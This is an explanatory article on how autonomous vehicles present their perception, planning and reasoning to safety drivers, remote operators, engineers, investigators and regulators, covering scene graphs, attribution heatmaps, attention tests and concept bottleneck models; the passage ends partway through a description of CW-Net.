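# How autonomous vehicles explain their driving decisions to human overseers

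## Who oversees a self-driving car, and what do they need to know?

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. People still oversee the car. Some sit in it and can take the wheel, some answer its requests from an office, and others study its records after something has gone wrong. An explanation here is any account of a driving decision that these overseers can read. It may be a picture of the scene as the software reconstructed it, a map of the pixels that influenced the decision, a statement of what would have changed the outcome, or a sentence that gives a reason.

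A car with nobody in the driver's seat is on a street with one lane each way. Vehicles are stopped along the right-hand kerb, and a delivery van further up the row juts into the lane. The car stops beside the row, a few metres short of the van, and stays there while traffic builds up behind it. Someone has to decide whether the car should wait, pull out across the centre line, or stay where it is until a person comes to fetch it.

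The right choice depends on why the car stopped, which someone watching from the pavement can't tell. If the software has classed the van as traffic waiting in a queue, the car could wait there for hours. If the sensors have detected a child between two parked cars, telling the car to drive on would be dangerous. The car may also have stopped because its software interpreted the scene correctly but does not allow it to cross a solid line, or because a sensor failed.

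### From sensors to a trajectory

The design of the driving software affects how much anyone can find out about the reason for a decision. A modular system divides the work into stages. Perception turns camera images and laser and radar returns into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. Prediction estimates each object's likely movements. Planning compares candidate trajectories, each a series of timed positions for the car over the next few seconds, and picks one. Control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

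A common way to do the planning step is to give each candidate trajectory $\tau$ a cost,

$$J(\tau) = \sum_k w_k\, c_k(\tau),$$

and to drive the cheapest. Each $c_k$ measures one undesirable thing, such as closeness to an object, a broken traffic rule or lost time, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much it counts. In the stopped car, "stay here" has come out cheaper than "pull out round the van". An engineer with the log can see which term made the difference. If the object list has the van down as queueing traffic, the fault lies in an earlier stage, and the log shows that too. This only goes so far, because the stages of a modern system usually contain neural networks of their own. The log will show that perception labelled the van as queueing, and it won't show why.

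An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or directly to controls. Developers typically adjust its internal numbers, possibly billions of them, until its output resembles recorded human driving. This procedure doesn't require the network to produce an object list or a table of costs. For the stopped car, the log would hold the camera images, a trajectory that keeps the car stationary, and between them many layers of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. The van probably affects those numbers, but the log has no entry for it. Developers accept this because a hand-designed object list discards information. For example, the list may omit a driver climbing back into the van, a cue that an end-to-end network can learn to use without anyone defining it.

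Vision-language-action models (VLAs) seem to restore a step that people can read. A VLA takes in camera images and text and produces both language and driving actions. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on driving, so that it can write something like "van parked ahead, oncoming lane occupied, wait" and plan a trajectory to go with it. The text it writes before or alongside the trajectory is its reasoning trace. Researchers call a trace faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the trajectory, and they have to test whether it does.

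### The overseers and their questions

The safety driver has the least time. *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of state rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, describes a test driver who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road and can take over immediately. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so the driver may have a second or two to act. They can override everything the software does, but have no time to read a paragraph. They need to know what the car saw, and in particular whether it has registered the hazard that they can already see through the windscreen. The van is hardly a problem with a safety driver aboard, because the driver can steer round it.

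A remote operator has seconds, or perhaps a few minutes, to respond. The car is usually stationary or slow by then, and the pressure comes from the traffic behind it. Depending on the company, the operator can answer a question, suggest a path or, in a few systems, move the car. The operator has not seen the last hundred metres of the drive, so needs to know both what the car has detected and why it has stopped.

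Engineers have days or weeks to study a decision, with the full logs, and can rerun the scene in simulation. They can change the software, its training data or its map. They usually want to know what would have changed the decision. For example, they can remove a van from the simulated scene, and if the car still does not move, the van was not the reason it stayed still.

An investigator starts work after a crash or a violation and has months or longer to establish the cause and recommend remedies, but cannot change the car. The investigator needs to know why the car acted as it did, which means examining the people involved as well as the software. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does much of this work. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about a robotaxi that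 passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. The agency published it seven weeks after the incident and left the probable cause for later.

Regulators need to know whether an incident is likely to happen again. California's DMV could once only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 also let it reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, or require a test driver in the car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Regulators also approve some changes in advance. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, as it moved into new areas with a new vehicle.

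The DMV has also restricted Waymo. On 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways after several had entered an active construction closure, as Nusca reported in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrective action by the company. Freeway rides gradually resumed from late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones. An accurate explanation of one stop would not have told the DMV much, because it needs to know how thousands of cars will behave at roadworks that haven't been set up yet.

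The times in this table are rough.

| Overseer | Time available | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | A second or two | What did the car see? |
| Remote operator | Seconds to minutes | What did it see, and why has it stopped? |
| Engineer | Days to weeks | What would have changed the decision? |
| Investigator | Months or longer | Why did it do this? |
| Regulator | Days to months | Will it do it again? |

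### Remote assistance and remote driving

"Remote operator" covers two different jobs. In the California DMV's draft, a remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a revised goal, while a remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, including braking and steering. An assistant dealing with the van might confirm that the vehicles are parked, or draw a path round them, which the software would check and then follow once the oncoming lane was clear. A remote driver would steer the van themselves while watching the video.

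A remote driver takes over the software's job, so they mainly need an up-to-date view of the car's surroundings and can largely ignore the software's reasons. A remote assistant gives the software an answer to work with, so they need to understand what the software couldn't resolve.

Delay also affects remote driving and remote assistance differently. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which is critical of the industry, gives average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. When a car is already stopped behind a van, a delay of that length is short compared with the time a person needs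 to take in the street.

Most of the seven companies rule out remote driving. Specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can offer only information or advice, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla, the exception, told the senator in its own letter that staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and with a cap of 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese services Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving.

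### How robotaxi companies arrange oversight in late 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Its *Fleet response* (2024), to which the company still referred Congress in 2026, describes how remote agents see live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. They can also rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. The software and the agents communicate mostly through questions and answers. At a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, the software might send a request to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. Agents can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. In one of the company's examples, which is similar to the case of the van, the car was on a blocked, narrow street, and an agent guided it into a private driveway, which the software normally avoids,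 to let a truck through.

Waymo's remote agents respond to individual requests rather than watching one car throughout its trip. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes a pool of agents, each certified for certain kinds of request. The system sends each request to an available agent, who answers within seconds on average and then returns to the pool. Waymo assesses agents on correctness and handling time, so anything that takes long to read counts against them. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

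Other companies show the agent a plan. According to Motional's letter, a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point comes to a safe stop and sends its remote centre some context and a proposed plan, which the agent approves or replaces with another. In the case of the van, the agent would see the proposed path round it and could approve it. May Mobility's agents likewise approve or suggest choices that would take the car outside its pre-approved behaviour. Zoox's tool shows what the software has detected and what it plans to do next. Between them, the seven companies' letters mention scenes, questions and plans, but none describes the car sending a stated reason for its stop, so an agent has to infer the reason from the other information.

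Motional also wrote that unusual static obstacles, the category that includes the van, had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Those percentages don't show how many such requests remain. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complained that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo did say that its software resolves the vast majority of its own requests before an agent answers.

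Waymo also has not published how many vehicles each agent covers, a ratio it treats as confidential. It did report having about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of just over 3,000 vehicles, both as of 17 February 2026, which works out to roughly 43 vehicles per agent on duty. This is a poor measure of workload because some of the fleet is always parked or charging and agents take requests from a common queue. It is also out of date, since the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 by October, as Stumpf noted in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

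The school bus incident in Austin shows how remote assistance can fail when an agent answers a car's question incorrectly. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance a prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", according to the NTSB. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, but nobody was hurt.

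Every company had assured the senator that its software would disregard dangerous advice, and his office cites this case as a reason for doubt. The doubt seems fair for questions of this kind. The software can check a proposed path against the objects it detects, and Waymo's letter cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The answer to a yes-or-no question about the bus's signals is harder to check. If the software sent the question because its own reading was uncertain, it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what the agent had on screen.

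## What can the car show of the scene it has built?

The tools that robotaxi companies describe for their remote staff mostly show the detected objects, the road and sometimes the planned path. This picture comes from a structured scene representation, a machine-readable account of the surroundings such as a list of objects or a map seen from above. An overseer who can see the street, or a video of it, can check whether the software's picture is correct.

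### From object lists to cost maps

To build an object list, a network called a detector draws a box round each vehicle, person and cone in each new set of images and gives the box a class and a confidence score. A tracker matches these boxes with the ones from a moment earlier, so that a van keeps the same identity number, and works out each object's speed and heading from its change in position. *XAI-Interpreter* (Ünal, Öksüz and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of this kind in simulation, with each vehicle's number, width, length, speed, heading and distance from the car. The entry for the delivery van might describe it as stationary and 6 metres ahead, with a probability of 0.7 that it is queueing and 0.3 that it is parked.

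A safety driver can check a label such as "queueing" against the view through the windscreen almost at once. A remote operator gets more from the probabilities, since a score of 0.7 shows that the label may need correcting. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the vans with that score really are queueing. Displays also tend to leave out boxes with low scores, so a gap between two parked cars may look empty on the screen even though the car has weakly detected a child there.

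Many recent systems merge their camera images into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid laid flat on the road around the car. *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each about 2 metres across and holding 256 learned numbers. Nobody can read those numbers directly, so developers train small networks, called heads, to turn them into something visible. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) has a head that draws a map of road boundaries, lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and the drivable area. An overseer can use that map to check whether the software has put the centre line in the right place.

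The car's view of the scene is limited, and a display should mark where it ends. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that one research model, VAD, described objects badly because its view covers only 60 by 30 metres. If the car is in the middle, the view ends 30 metres ahead. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about two seconds, which is little warning for pulling out round a van.

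An occupancy grid gives each cell a probability that something fills it, without identifying what. It can therefore show a ladder that has fallen off the van, even if the detector has no class for ladders. But large cells can make a clear path look blocked. When Weng and colleagues checked recorded human drives against a grid with half-metre cells, 0.32% appeared to end in collisions that had not happened, and a finer grid removed all of these errors. Someone judging the gap beside the van from half-metre cells could likewise conclude that the car won't fit when it will.

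A lane graph records where each lane runs, which lanes it joins and what marking separates it from its neighbours. It lets the operator check whether the software has a permitted route round the van. Predicted paths add one or more likely movements for each road user. If they show the van moving off within three seconds, the operator has a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for why the car is waiting.

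Cost maps come closest to the decision. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026) traces a line of learned planners that use them, from the neural motion planner of Zeng and colleagues to ST-P3, which learns what researchers call a cost volume. A cost volume holds a cost $C_t(x,y)$ for being at each position at each future moment $t$. In the simplest form, the total that the planner compares is the sum of these costs along each trajectory:

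$$J(\tau) = \sum_t C_t(x_t, y_t).$$

An engineer can draw the volume as a series of heat maps and see, for example, that the oncoming lane has a high cost now but a low one five seconds from now. However, a learned cost has no label, and unlike a cost with separate terms, it may combine the solid line and the oncoming traffic in a single number.

### A scene graph of the stopped car

In a scene graph, nodes stand for road users and lanes, and edges stand for relations between them, such as "in front of" or "in the same lane". A small graph for the stopped car might look like this, including the mistake that would leave the car waiting for hours.

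| Node | Relation | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Car | in | Own lane |
| Van | in front of | Car |
| Van | queueing in | Own lane |
| Other stopped vehicles | parked beside | Kerb |
| Cyclist | approaching in | Oncoming lane |
| Own lane | separated by a solid line from | Oncoming lane |

The third row is wrong because the van is parked. A map seen from above would show the van in the same place whether it was queueing or parked, so the mistake is visible in the graph but not on the map. Software can work out a relation such as "in front of" with a geometric rule, but "queueing in" takes more judgement and usually a trained classifier.

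In *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use a standard human-factors model with three levels of awareness: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending it and projecting what comes next. An object list serves the first level, a scene graph the second and predicted paths the third. They also warn that fixed vocabularies of entities and relations rest on simplified situations and may fail in complex or unexpected ones. A graph can therefore miss the driver climbing back into the van, just as an object list can. However, a fixed vocabulary lets software check safety rules automatically.

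Even a graph without errors doesn't show why the car stopped. The car could be waiting for the van, the cyclist, or something that should not matter. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated planner that wrongly brakes for mailboxes and billboards beside the road, as a network might if drivers in its training recordings happened to slow near them. In one scene with three such objects, the planner travelled 23.0 metres, compared with 35.9 metres when the objects were masked. A perfect object list would have shown the car moving slowly on a clear road, without showing the reason.

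The scene also doesn't determine how well a car drives. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares two systems with nearly identical perception modules, which score 61.37 and 44.31 on the same driving test. Changing how one of them handles reference lines and other vehicles' motion narrowed the 17-point gap by only about 3 points.

### Displays that the planner does not use

In a classic modular system, the planner works from the object list, so a screen that displays the list shows the planner's actual input. End-to-end models can also produce lists and maps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD, an influential research model that organizes detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and occupancy to support the final plan. Whether the planner uses any of these outputs depends on how the model's components are connected.

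PARA-Drive's planner takes the BEV grid and some information about the car itself, such as the navigation command. Separate heads use the same grid to predict the map, other vehicles' motion and occupancy, but the planner doesn't use their outputs. Weng and colleagues point out that developers can switch these heads off, or run them only for safety checks and displays, which makes the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. The trajectory is the same either way. If the map head draws the van in the wrong place, the planner may still have handled the van correctly, and the reverse can happen too.

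Training the branches also shapes the grid that the planner reads. When Weng and colleagues left out the occupancy head during training, collisions rose from 0.20% to 0.64%. Without the map head, the collision rate hardly changed, but the share of planned points outside the correct lane rose from 1.20% to 3.03%. An error in the shared grid will therefore often appear both on the screen and in the plan. These figures come from comparing plans with recorded drives, so a bad plan could not affect what happened next.

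Other design choices can widen the gap between what the screen shows and what the planner uses. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that models drove more robustly when they compressed the scene before passing it to the planner. A display drawn from the uncompressed version could include details that never reached the planner. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) argues for removing some modules because planning depends little on their outputs. An overseer would then lose any display based on those outputs.

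GridDriver, a language model that plans from BEV features, ties what it displays more closely to its planning. It produces 18 icons, for states such as following or yielding, from the same internal state as the trajectory. An icon therefore reflects information that was available when the planner made its decision, but it doesn't show that the planner used that information. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) studied another driving model that packs its plan into a single internal state. A simple classifier could recover the navigation command from the first layer onwards, but the model's own planner produced its best trajectories only from the last layer, so information can be present well before the planner can use it well.

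### Testing whether the plan depends on an object

The direct test is to remove an object from the planner's input and see whether the plan moves. Guo and colleagues do this to SparseDrive, an end-to-end model whose planning stage takes in the features of the 50 most confident detections. They run the model once and store its detections. They then set one object's features to zero, leave everything else alone and rerun only the planning stage. The reliance of the plan on object $i$ is

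$$r_i = \lVert f(Q, e) - f(Q_{\setminus i}, e) \rVert_2,$$

where $f$ is the planner, $Q$ the set of object features, $e$ the state of the car itself and $Q_{\setminus i}$ the same set without object $i$. For the van, a large $r_i$ would mean that the planner had taken it into account. A value near zero would point the engineer to the cyclist, or to something else.

Guo and colleagues check whether this reliance makes sense by giving each object a separate plausibility score based on its class, the detector's confidence, its time to collision and whether it is in the car's way. They tested 81 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short driving scenes. SparseDrive mostly relies on the right objects, since removing one that could physically matter changed the path by a relative 0.046 on average, compared with 0.005 for one that could not.

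However, in a typical frame, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan by 0.048, as much as an average relevant one. The comparison is slightly unfair, since it sets the largest of several dozen values against a mean, but it shows that some plans depend on irrelevant objects. Suppressing the suspect objects changed the model's average distance from the human driver's path by less than 0.1 metres, so the usual accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

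The test has several limits:

- It covers only objects that the detector has found.
- Guo and colleagues reset the planner's memory for each frame, so the results leave out anything that depends on what happened earlier.
- Zeroed features are probably unlike anything the planner met in training, and part of the shift may be a reaction to the odd input.
- If the van and a parked car would each have been enough to stop the car, removing either one alone changes nothing. Guo and colleagues plan a version that tests groups of objects.

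The test also works only if the planner reads object features. PARA-Drive's planner doesn't read its object list, so deleting the van from that list would leave the plan unchanged even if the van had caused the stop. An engineer would have to erase the van from the shared grid or the camera images instead.

### Tying sentences to the scene

Reading a scene graph takes time and some training, so researchers have tried to attach language to the structure. *DriveLM* (2023), by Sima, Renz and colleagues, arranges questions and answers about a driving scene in a graph, with edges that run from perception through prediction to planning. For the stopped car, the questions might be what is ahead, whether the van is likely to move, and what the car should do, with each answer serving as context for the next question. An engineer can look for the first wrong answer. But the answers are generated text,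 and a correct chain does not prove that the car's trajectory depended on it.

Hint-AD, from 2024, generates its sentences from the driving model's intermediate outputs. Ding and colleagues start with a trained UniAD or VAD and freeze it, so that adding language cannot change how it drives. They extract the BEV grid, each detected object's track and predicted motion, and the planned trajectory. A small network merges each object's track and motion, then converts all the outputs into a form that the language model LLaMA-2-7B can process. Language training updates only this network and some added layers, 87 million parameters in all.

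Part of that training consists of questions about the driving model's outputs: how many objects of each type it has detected, where a given object is and how fast it is moving, and which points the planned path goes through. The correct answer is whatever the driving model produced, including any errors. This is the right target for an overseer. If the model has detected three parked vehicles, the text should report three even if there are four.

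Ding and colleagues then measured how far the text departed from those intermediate outputs. They compared Hint-AD on UniAD with a "declarative" version that does not use the outputs to generate its text. Lower values are better. Distances are in metres and speed is in metres per second.

| Mismatch between text and driving model | Hint-AD | Declarative version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects per class | 2.36 | 5.82 |
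| Position of an object | 1.22 | 10.01 |
| Speed of an object | 0.51 | 1.98 |
| Car's planned position in 2 seconds | 2.98 | 10.12 |

The improvement is large, but the test uses the same four kinds of question as the training. A 3-metre error in the car's own planned position is also too big in the van example, where it could change whether the plan is to wait or pull out.

The evidence on reasons is weaker. To build the Nu-X dataset, which covers 34,000 frames, Ding and colleagues had five annotators watch nuScenes videos and describe what the car did and why it might have done so, then used GPT-4V to vary the wording. People drove the cars in those videos, so Hint-AD learns to give the reasons an observer would attribute to a human driver, which may differ from what led UniAD to its plan. On CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written text, the VAD version scored 22.4, against 19.0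 for GPT-4o given the images and six examples. The UniAD version scored 21.7 with tracks, predicted motion and the plan as inputs and 18.6 without them, so a model can evidently get most of the score without access to the plan.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*ALN-P3* (Ma, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) built directly on Hint-AD and let the language training change the driving model as well. Training pulls each object's internal features towards a human-written caption, and pulls the predicted and planned paths towards the language model's output. These extra steps are used only during training, so they don't slow the driving model on the road. The CIDEr score on Nu-X rose to 28.6, from 22.4 for Hint-AD, and the collision rate fell to 0.16%, from 0.22% for the original VAD.

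Those numbers do not show that the text describes the driving model more accurately. Ma and colleagues did not repeat Hint-AD's comparison of the text with the model's outputs, and training the text to match human captions rewards a correct description of the scene even where the model has made a mistake. In one of their examples, the generated text attributes a steady speed to freely flowing traffic, while the human annotation also mentions a traffic light. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is based on a test of what influenced the plan.

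*LMAD* (2025) tries both approaches, freezing the driving part in one version and letting the language training adjust it in the other. The adjustment is meant to direct the driving part towards the elements that matter for the plan. *DRIFT* (2026) instead makes the language model optional during driving. Its planner trains on stand-in signals that imitate the language model's internal output, because training on the real signals made the driving worse. The planner can accept the real signals later without retraining, but it can also run on the stand-ins while a sentence is on the screen, so an overseer would need to know which signals it was using.

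GridDriver can write its explanation before or after it plans, but on the vehicle it does so afterwards. A reviewer compared explanations for 200 nuScenes frames with the camera images and found 80.0% fully correct and 87.0% correct in their main statement. This comparison tests grounding, or agreement with the scene, but does not show whether the stated cause influenced the trajectory. The explanation on screen can also lag behind the plan. In a research-vehicle trial where the system planned but did not steer, GridDriver made 9.4 plans a second and kept each finished sentence on screen for at least two seconds to prevent flicker. It can make nearly 19 new plans in that time. The icons need no text generation, so they can change with every plan.

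## Which inputs or concepts drove the decision?

Guo and colleagues removed objects from SparseDrive's input and scored each object by the resulting change in the plan. Such scores are called attributions. For models that read camera images and keep no object list, researchers instead score pixels or regions of the image and display the scores as a heatmap. Other researchers explain a decision using a few named concepts, such as "approaching a stopped vehicle", or search for concepts among the numbers inside the network.

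### Gradient heatmaps

Take one number that the network outputs for a camera image $x$, such as the planned speed, and call it $S(x)$. The simplest heatmap is its gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the planned speed changes as that pixel changes. Software gets all these values from one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses. If the pixels on the back of the delivery van have large values, slight changes there would alter the car's speed.

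Slight changes can be a poor guide. Suppose the planned speed is already zero and several cues each support stopping. No small change to a pixel will move it, so the gradient can be close to zero on the very van that caused the stop. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often plain black, to the real one:

$$a_i = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x})} dt.$$

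Here $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The scores add up to the difference in output between the two images, but they depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, $x_i-\bar{x}_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black van would score zero. Grad-CAM, another common method, takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer and produces coarser patches.

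In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) made an early driving heatmap for PilotNet, an Nvidia network that turned a front-camera image into a steering angle. They combined the strongest activations from each layer instead of using gradients. The heatmap highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On a road without markings, it highlighted the parked cars that showed where the edge of the road was.

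The researchers also tested whether the highlighted regions affected steering. Across 200 images, they shifted those regions sideways and left everything else in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. They had first widened each region by 30 pixels, so the result is evidence that the general area mattered, but not that the exact highlighted pixels did.

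### Masking parts of the image

A removal method hides part of the input and measures what happens to the output. *RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, describes a version that covers the image with a large number of random masks. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M)\, M_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]},$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $M$ a random mask and $M_i$ equals 1 if the pixel stays visible and 0 if the mask hides it. Apart from some smoothing at the masks' edges, this is the average output over all the masks that leave pixel $i$ visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. If the average planned speed is unusually low whenever the van's pixels are visible, the van is holding the car back. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it would work even on a supplier's closed software. But it has to run the network many times for a single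 frame, which suits an engineer better than a safety driver.

A mask can also cover a whole object, such as a van. The software hides everything in the box around the van, runs the model again and gives the van a single score for how much the decision changed. An overseer can read "van" faster than a pixel map with red across the van's rear doors. However, a pixel map could highlight things that have no box of their own, such as the van's open door or a puddle in the oncoming lane.

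Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two tests for evaluating a heatmap without asking people whether it looks right. The deletion test hides pixels in order from highest-scoring to lowest and tracks how quickly the output falls. A steep fall leaves a small area under the curve and indicates a better heatmap. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and a quick rise in the output indicates a better heatmap. In image classification, the output is the probability of a class. For a driving model, researchers need another measure, such as how closely the decision matches the one made from the full image.

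Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a deletion test to compare object masking with three pixel-level methods. They trained three small models on 500 two-frame clips to predict whether accelerating, steering left and steering right were each available. For a fair comparison, they masked the same share of the image with each method, up to 60%. A smaller area under the deletion curve means that masking disrupted the predictions more, which they call higher fidelity.

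| Model | Object masking | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

Object masking performed best each time, but it beat integrated gradients by only about 1 point on the first model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also suits the test, because it selects objects by masking them and the test masks them again.

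Five licensed drivers also rated how convincing the heatmaps were, from 1 to 5. Object-level maps averaged 4.20, 3.52 and 3.82 on the three models, compared with 3.43, 2.99 and 3.24 for the best pixel-level maps. However, hiding a large box tends to change the output more, and large boxes usually belong to nearby vehicles, which people expect to matter. The van could therefore get a high score partly because it takes up a large share of the picture.

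### Heatmaps that ignore the network

A heatmap that outlines the van looks like a sensible explanation even if it doesn't depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on the network should change.

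Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. It barely changed those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, or from guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so anyone judging by eye could have taken the map for a genuine explanation.

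In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing general about the images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Some heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. On the street with the van, such a filter would trace the vehicles, kerb and lane markings, which an overseer expects to see highlighted.

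These experiments used image classifiers, and whether a method passes can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the answer, and guided backpropagation passed. Street scenes also contain many objects, so a method that fails on photographs of single birds may still be usable on a driving model. A sensible check is to randomise the driving model's own weights and see whether its heatmap changes.

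### Attention weights

Many driving models are transformers, networks that repeatedly update each internal item by mixing in information from the others. Attention weights are the proportions used in each mixture. The model already calculates them, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation, and their name suggests that they show what the model "looked at".

Researchers doubted early on that attention alone shows what drove a decision. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) used attention to find image regions that might affect steering, then filtered out those that did not. In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) were more confident in attention. Their planner reads a list of objects instead of an image, and they proposed using its attention weights to show which objects matter. To test this, they gave a rule-based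 driver only the object with the most attention and counted collisions. This can show that the object matters for safe driving, but the rule-based driver's behaviour reveals little about what influenced PlanT.

A more direct test came in November 2026. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, used PlanT's successor, which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, had built so that researchers could easily add, move or delete objects. They took more than 80,000 simulated scenes, removed each object in turn and calculated its relevance:

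$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed when object $o$ disappears, and $\text{ADE}_o$ is the average displacement error between the old and new planned paths. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ exceeds 1. A van can qualify by making the car slow down (the first term) or swerve (the second).

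The two constants allow for noise in the planner, whose output shifts slightly when the same objects arrive in a different order. In 99% of cases this noise stayed below 2.0 metres per second and 1.5 metres. These thresholds are high for city driving. An object that slowed the car by 1.5 metres per second would count as irrelevant, so some of the apparent errors of attention may be attention to objects with a small but real effect.

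Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried three ways of combining the attention weights: using only the last layer, adding up all layers, and multiplying the layers together to follow information through the network. None found every relevant object. A more lenient threshold caught more of them but also admitted many that had little effect. Using only the last layer, a popular choice, did worst. Attention worked well on straight roads with a single lane in each direction and less well on multi-lane roads and at junctions. The van might therefore be a fairly easy case, and an overseer would get less help in more complicated scenes.

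### Decisions through named concepts

Even an accurate heatmap that highlights a van doesn't show whether the network treated the van as parked, queueing or about to move off. Concept-based methods try to identify which of these concepts the network used.

In the original form, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) sets out, one network $g$ converts the input into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and a second network $f$ makes the prediction from those scores alone:

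$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Inputs can affect the prediction only through the concepts, and someone must label the training data with those concepts. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) extended the approach to vehicle control, where a model makes a series of decisions over time instead of classifying a single image.

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) adds a bottleneck to an existing planner. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) applied it to an experimental planner from Motional and tested it on a real car. The planner starts from the objects that perception has found and considers 146 candidate trajectories. It encodes each candidate, together with the scene, as a vector $z_i$. A final layer turns each vector into a reward, which is higher for more human-like driving, and the car takes the trajectory with the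 highest reward.

CW-Net replaces this final layer with two new parts. A classifier $C$ turns each vector into scores for eight or ten concepts, depending on the dataset, and a new reward layer $R'$ ranks the trajectories from those scores:

$$r'_i = R'\big(C(z_i)\big).$$

Kenny and colleagues froze the rest of the planner and trained the classifier and the reward layer together. The classifier had to match human-readable labels such as "Close to cyclist", and the reward layer had to choose the same trajectory as the original planner.

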